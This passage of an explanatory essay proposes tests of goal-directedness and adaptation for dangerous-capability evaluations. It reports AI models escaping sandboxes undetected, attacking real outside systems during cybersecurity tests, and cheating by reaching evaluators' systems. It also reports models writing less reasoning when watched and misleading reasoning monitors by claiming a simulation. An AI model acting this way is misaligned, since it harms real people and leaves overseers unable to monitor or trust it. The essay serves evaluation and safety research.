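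*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that most of these results assume the tester knows the goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system whose own goal differs from the outcome the tester measures. The tester can then infer nothing about the system's future choices from its behaviour without some knowledge of how the goal and the outcome are related. If they are closely related, the tester can infer something, though less than if they were the same.

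### Goals that are too coarse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because any goal can be described more finely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to stave off hunger, and it may want it now or be content to wait. Whatever goal the tester infers, a critic can add a condition that fits all the behaviour so far. In the example with four directories, the critic could replace "save in A" with "save in A or, failing that, in B".

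Each added condition implies a prediction, though, which the tester can check by removing B as well. Small differences between goals often affect behaviour in regular ways. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of someone training for a marathon who also wants to avoid injury, and who still goes for practice runs but lengthens them gradually. A test can never eliminate every finer description, so the tester should report which goals remain possible. A safety evaluator may not need to narrow them further if they would all lead to the same harm.

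Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Wandering at random there looks the same as pursuing cheese, because no move brings the mouse closer to it. The two also look the same if every move leads to the goal. MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score is zero when the agent cannot affect the outcome, but they warn that a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of goal-directedness. The tester therefore has to use situations in which some actions serve the goal better than others.

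Working out an agent's goal is harder when other agents are present. If one mouse moves away from the cheese while another is watching, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, the tester has to know what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. A test with one agent and a computer avoids this problem, but its result may not apply when agents compete.

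Examining a system's internals may not show which goal its behaviour serves either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. They conclude that the same goal can take too many internal forms. But raw weights are difficult to interpret, and Xu and Rivera had some success classifying language models from their activations.

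Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating measures of goal-directedness as useful heuristics, provided researchers state their assumptions. Such a heuristic is enough for the tests described here, in which the tester fixes the environment and candidate goals in advance.

### Goals from the prompt and goals the model brings

Nearly all the language-model tests described so far state the goal in the prompt, so success shows at most that the model's behaviour is guided by the outcome it was told to pursue. MacDermott and colleagues therefore count the instruction among the variables that define a prompted model's goal.

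A model may also have goals from its training that no prompt mentions. One way to look for them is to give an agent fifty turns on a computer and no task. Suppose it usually sorts the files into folders. The experimenter could break the command it uses to sort them. If the agent found another way, sorted files would be a plausible goal. But the agent might also be guessing what the computer's owner would like, in which case it would be following an implied instruction. ARC-AGI-3 has a similar limit, because it gives no instructions but rewards players for finding the goal its designers chose.

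An experimenter could instead set a task in which two options serve the goal equally well. When Arghal and colleagues offered their agent two equally short routes, it usually took the one with a useless key. Moving the key between the routes would show whether the agent follows the key or prefers a certain route. Lengthening the route with the key would show how much further the agent will travel for it.

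An experimenter could also give a model many unrelated tasks and look for a result that it produces in all of them. Suppose it always saves a copy of its notes outside its working directory. The experimenter could block its usual way of doing this and make the copy useless for the task. If the model still found a way to save one, the task would be a poor explanation for the behaviour. Putting a copy there in advance, as in Ward and colleagues' test of intention, would show whether the model saves one only so that a copy exists.

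### Losing an assigned goal

An agent may also stop pursuing its assigned goal during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied this in a simulated investment firm in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The agent's prompt tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each turn represents a quarter, in which the agent receives market data and buys or sells stocks. Some stocks suit one goal and the rest suit the other.

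In one experiment, the agent received emails and news articles that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal but did not instruct it to switch. The drift score compares the share of the budget that the agent puts into suitable stocks with and without this pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with low emissions as the goal. A more forceful prompt reduced drift in every case.

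The difference between the two goals might mean that the models already preferred low emissions, but the messages against profit may just have been more persuasive. Messages that appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest worked best. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the experiments cover only goals given in the prompt and recommends studying goals that come from training.

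In a second experiment, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In 240 simulations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable stocks more than it did in comparison runs. But in the hardest condition, with 64 quarters of profit-seeking and messages in favour of profit, it left many of its old stocks unsold and scored 0.72 for drift through inaction.

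Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with one word repeated to the same length mostly reduced drift, so distance from the instructions was probably not the cause. When they cleared the context but kept the stocks, drift no longer grew with the length of the phase. When they replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replies, as it would if the agent were copying its record. Most of the correlations behind this result were not statistically significant, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

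Pattern completion can also make an agent appear to pursue its goal. Under pressure, the agent can keep acting in line with the goal by repeating its earlier trades. After a planned switch it has to stop repeating them, so its behaviour then is better evidence of what guides it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested newer models in the same simulation. These models hardly drifted in 30 quarters under pressure alone. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini, whose drift from profit towards low emissions was recorded in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to profit.

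Some of what looked like drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did worse when the prompt did not explicitly say that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency department where the agent had to put insured patients first, most of the newer models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

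An agent's own record can have the same effect. After agents had pursued profit for 15 quarters, Menon and colleagues edited the prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched to the new goal. If the researchers had changed the market's rules instead of the goal, Qwen3-235B or the standard Claude might have found a new way to make money and seemed to be following its instructions. A tester can check for this by giving the agent a record of pursuing one goal and a prompt that states another, then changing the rules so that the two goals require different actions.

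## Using the test in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The result helps the developer decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra therefore met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

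Such evaluations measure capability, or what a model can do. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, also produced evidence of propensity, or what a model tends to do when it has a choice. AISI asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. A Chinese press account of the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards. The model refused in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try, it escaped the least protected sandbox without setting off an alarm 45 per cent of the time.

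The refusals are evidence of propensity, and the success rate is evidence of capability. If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent (0.36 × 0.45) of all runs in the weakest one. That figure alone would understate what the model could do if someone stopped it from refusing.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't cause a certain harm or because it won't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes both arguments. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that the expected harm from their known misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend) is low.

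### What safety frameworks ask for

Developers use safety frameworks to set out which capabilities call for extra precautions. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.

The misalignment threshold refers directly to goal-directedness. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". It includes no method for measuring that capacity. As the risk grows, Anthropic expects the case for safety to combine several kinds of evidence, including assessments showing that models can't carry out irreversible sabotage and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive, manipulate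 or sabotage.

Anthropic's thresholds therefore mention goal-directedness but require no particular test of it, and they do not address how a model adapts to obstacles. An adaptation test could still contribute, because the policy calls for strong arguments rather than results from a fixed list of tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in great detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

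One company's policy does not determine what other developers and regulators require. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, so its requirements may also be changing. Britain's AISI wants to help establish best practice but is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Developers' choices about what to measure can still influence the law. GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

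### What an unchanged task can miss

An agent's success in one environment can overstate how well it will do when its first plan fails. In the AGNI tests, some models that did better than others on the original tasks did worse on the changed ones, so an evaluator with only the original scores could have misjudged which model would cope better with obstacles.

Adaptation matters for safety because many safeguards, such as a blocked account or a closed network connection, are obstacles to an agent's first plan. Whether they work depends on what the agent does next. If the first plan always works in an evaluation, the agent has no reason to look for another, so the evaluation can understate what the agent would do if that plan were blocked.

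A configuration error made one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. It did no damage. A solvable version of the task might never have revealed this behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues give a more general reason to measure goal-directedness. They consider excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI system to use unethical or unsafe means in pursuit of a longer-term goal. They also point out that many ethical principles require goal-directedness to be only partial. For example, making money is good, but not by fraud. A useful test must therefore measure both how well an agent pursues an outcome and what it refuses to do to achieve that outcome.

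### Why a high score is not a warning by itself

Adaptation is useful in ordinary work. For example, someone who asks an agent for a report wants it to save the file in another directory when the first one is read-only. A high score on a harmless task matters for safety mainly when the model also has a dangerous skill, or when it succeeds by ignoring limits.

The test could also help developers build more autonomous agents. Everitt and colleagues note that a developer could use a measure of goal-directedness to monitor goal-directedness or to increase it. Singh and colleagues used the AGNI method to make both their evaluation tasks and 4,000 pairs of training tasks, and training on changed tasks made a small model better at adapting. Even if an evaluator keeps the test tasks private, a developer can train on similar ones.

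The results may also not carry over to the dangerous task. Singh and colleagues describe the adaptation they measured as bounded, and their results do not establish how agents would cope with several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. An agent that can work around a broken file converter may still lack the knowledge to recover from a failed laboratory procedure. These objections are good reasons to use adaptation tests alongside tests of specialist skills.

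### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal built from published work. Its versions come mainly from Singh and colleagues, and its skill tests mainly from Everitt and colleagues. The example is hypothetical.

1. Choose a harmless stand-in task that has the same general structure as the dangerous one but needs none of its dangerous knowledge. For example, an agent on an isolated computer has to convert several data files and combine them into a stock report. The instructions put one folder off limits, and that folder contains a finished report the agent could copy.
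2. Make four versions of each task. In the original, the usual conversion program works. In the changed version it fails, but a slower program works. The disclosed version is the same except that the instructions mention the failure. In the sham version, the usual program prints an equally prominent error but converts the files correctly, which helps to identify a stock response to errors.
3. Vary whether the instructions state the goal. In some runs of the original and changed versions, ask the agent only to list the installed programs, which does not require a report.
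4. Add a version with no permitted solution, in which both programs fail and only the off-limits report remains. The agent should then stop and explain the problem.
5. Test the necessary skills separately under the changed rules, using a fresh context for each test.
6. Fix the analysis before the first run, including the prompts, the software around the model, the number of runs and the main comparison.
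7. Score the outcome, the steps and the agent's respect for limits separately.

The stand-in reduces the harm that could follow if the isolation fails, but isolation is still necessary because an agent can go beyond the limits of a harmless task too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, after agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people, the institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations.

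Fixing the analysis in advance prevents the tester from searching the results for an impressive difference. If a tester makes ten independent comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level and no real differences exist, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look significant. Prompts can also affect the results. When Singh and colleagues asked one of their trained models to label the purpose of each command, its success on changed tasks rose from 29.5 to 32.6 per cent without further training.

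The plan also needs a rule for unfinished runs. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. In an adaptation test, an agent that repeats a broken command until it runs out of steps is showing the behaviour the test is meant to detect, so the tester should count that run as a failure rather than exclude it.

A single score would not show how an agent succeeded. Suppose two agents each produce the report in 75 of 100 runs. One always uses the slower program, while the other copies the off-limits report in 30 runs. The second agent is more worrying, even though it succeeds just as often. Singh and colleagues likewise recommend assessing behaviour throughout a run, because an agent can complete a task by harmful or forbidden means.

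The steps can help testers distinguish persistence from repetition. In another test by Everitt and colleagues, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell at a certain height, and could then give up or try again. They warn about a related task that a model may get stuck producing the same output, so although trying again is a natural sign of goal-directedness, testers cannot tell habit from deliberate choice by the number of attempts. They should count repeated commands separately from new methods.

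### How many runs the test needs

Suppose an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time in the original version and 60 per cent of the time in the changed one. The tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, which is called 80 per cent power. The tester also accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when none exists. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of independent runs needed for each version is approximately

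n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. For rates of 80 and 60 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 runs per version. Distinguishing 80 from 70 per cent takes about 290 runs per version. With 30 runs per version, the tester would detect the difference between 80 and 60 per cent only about 40 per cent of the time.

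Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about tasks in general, because an easy task tends to produce many successes and a hard one many failures. If the tester runs each task m times, and ρ is the correlation between the results of runs of the same task, then

independent runs = total runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 16 tasks, five runs of each and ρ = 0.5, the 80 runs are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. To match 80 independent runs, the tester would need 48 tasks, or 240 runs per version. Running one task 80 times could measure success on that task precisely, but would be equivalent to only about two independent runs. Using the same tasks in every version usually lowers the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out.

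Testers can also miss rare behaviour if they make too few runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of one AISI evaluation. At that rate, five independent runs would have a 31 per cent chance of showing no such behaviour. Even if an agent kept to its limits in all of 80 independent runs, its true rate of violations could be as high as 3.7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That could be far too high for an agent with access to important systems.

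### Which results would matter

In the table, "neither" means that a result does not yet support a conclusion about capability or propensity.

| Result | Bears on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely succeeds even in the original version | Neither | The task is too hard for it, or it is holding back |
| It changes method as often in the sham version as in the changed one | Neither | It may have a stock response to errors |
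| It fails in the changed version and cannot diagnose the fault when asked | Capability | It lacks a skill that it needs to adapt |
| It succeeds in all four versions and keeps to the limits | Capability | It can get round this kind of obstacle, which is useful in ordinary work |
| It passes the skill tests but often fails in the changed version | Propensity | It has abilities that it does not fully use |
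| It copies the off-limits report although a permitted method works | Propensity | It puts the outcome, or an easier route to it, above the limit |
| It finds a new way to produce the report when the instructions do not call for one | Propensity | It may be pursuing an outcome that nobody assigned |

An evaluator should combine the capability results with what is known about the model's dangerous skills. If two models do equally well on a test of specialist knowledge, but one succeeds on 80 per cent of the changed stand-in tasks and the other on 20 per cent, the first is more likely to recover when a real plan fails. Neither result shows that the model would choose to do harm.

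High scores are stronger evidence than low ones. An agent can regularly find new solutions only if it has the ability, but it can fail both the skill tests and the full task on purpose.

The results on propensity also have innocent explanations. An agent that copies the off-limits report may have overlooked the instruction, so the tester should ask the agent in a fresh context which folders it may use. An agent that produces a report without being asked may be guessing what the user wants. The tester could state that nobody needs a report and see whether the agent still produces one.

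### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网 reports that in one pre-release test in the December study, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. The figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or how much the suspicion changed its actions.

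Another measure uses signs of test awareness inside the model. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic linked these internal signs to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

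In an adaptation test, a broken program may look like a puzzle that somebody planted, so the model may search longer for a solution than it would in ordinary work. It may also avoid the off-limits folder because it suspects a trap. The tester would then overestimate how well the model adapts, how well it respects limits, or both.

Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't will not show whether suspecting a test affects how often the model breaks rules. A long, difficult run gives the model more opportunities both to mention a test and to break a rule. The model may also suspect a test without saying so. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

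A better method is to randomly vary how realistic the setting looks while keeping the task the same. Suppose the agent copies the off-limits report in 5 per cent of runs in an obviously artificial setting and 20 per cent in a realistic one. Testing only in the artificial setting would then underestimate the realistic rate by a factor of four. Detecting a difference of this size would take about 72 independent runs in each setting, by the formula above.

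### Models that discounted signs of a real environment

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. As they worked, the models received evidence that the environment differed from its description.

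In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after a closer investigation. The researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, edited the evidence the models saw, and checked whether their actions changed.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If its stated belief had been the main reason for its actions, weakening that belief should have changed them more.

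Mythos 5 could often interpret the evidence correctly. Separate copies that saw individual outputs from the run without the earlier context were much more likely to identify those outputs as signs of a real system. The model in the run resembles an agent that passes a skill test but does not use the skill in the full task. Anthropic calls this pattern biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

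Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its actions depended on whether it seemed to have permission. By contrast, Mythos 5's behaviour changed little in response to signs that the harm was real.

Another model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, stopped its attack in one run as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

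Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task. It attributes their behaviour partly to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. A test that scored only success would reward this persistence. The prompts had not stated which systems were in scope, so a tester who wants to measure whether models respect limits also has to state those limits clearly.

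Anthropic's earlier checks had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added a test with no permitted solution, similar to the fourth step of the proposed protocol. In a simulated exercise of this kind, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right about that, Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

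In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI studied simulated versions of a separate incident involving Mythos 5. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This recommendation is compatible with Anthropic's caution, because a harmful action in a simulation can reveal a problem without showing how often it would occur elsewhere.

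A model's reasoning can also mislead the system that scores the model. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its environment as simulated. The proposed protocol should therefore use a log of the agent's actions to score whether it respected limits, regardless of the reasons it gave.
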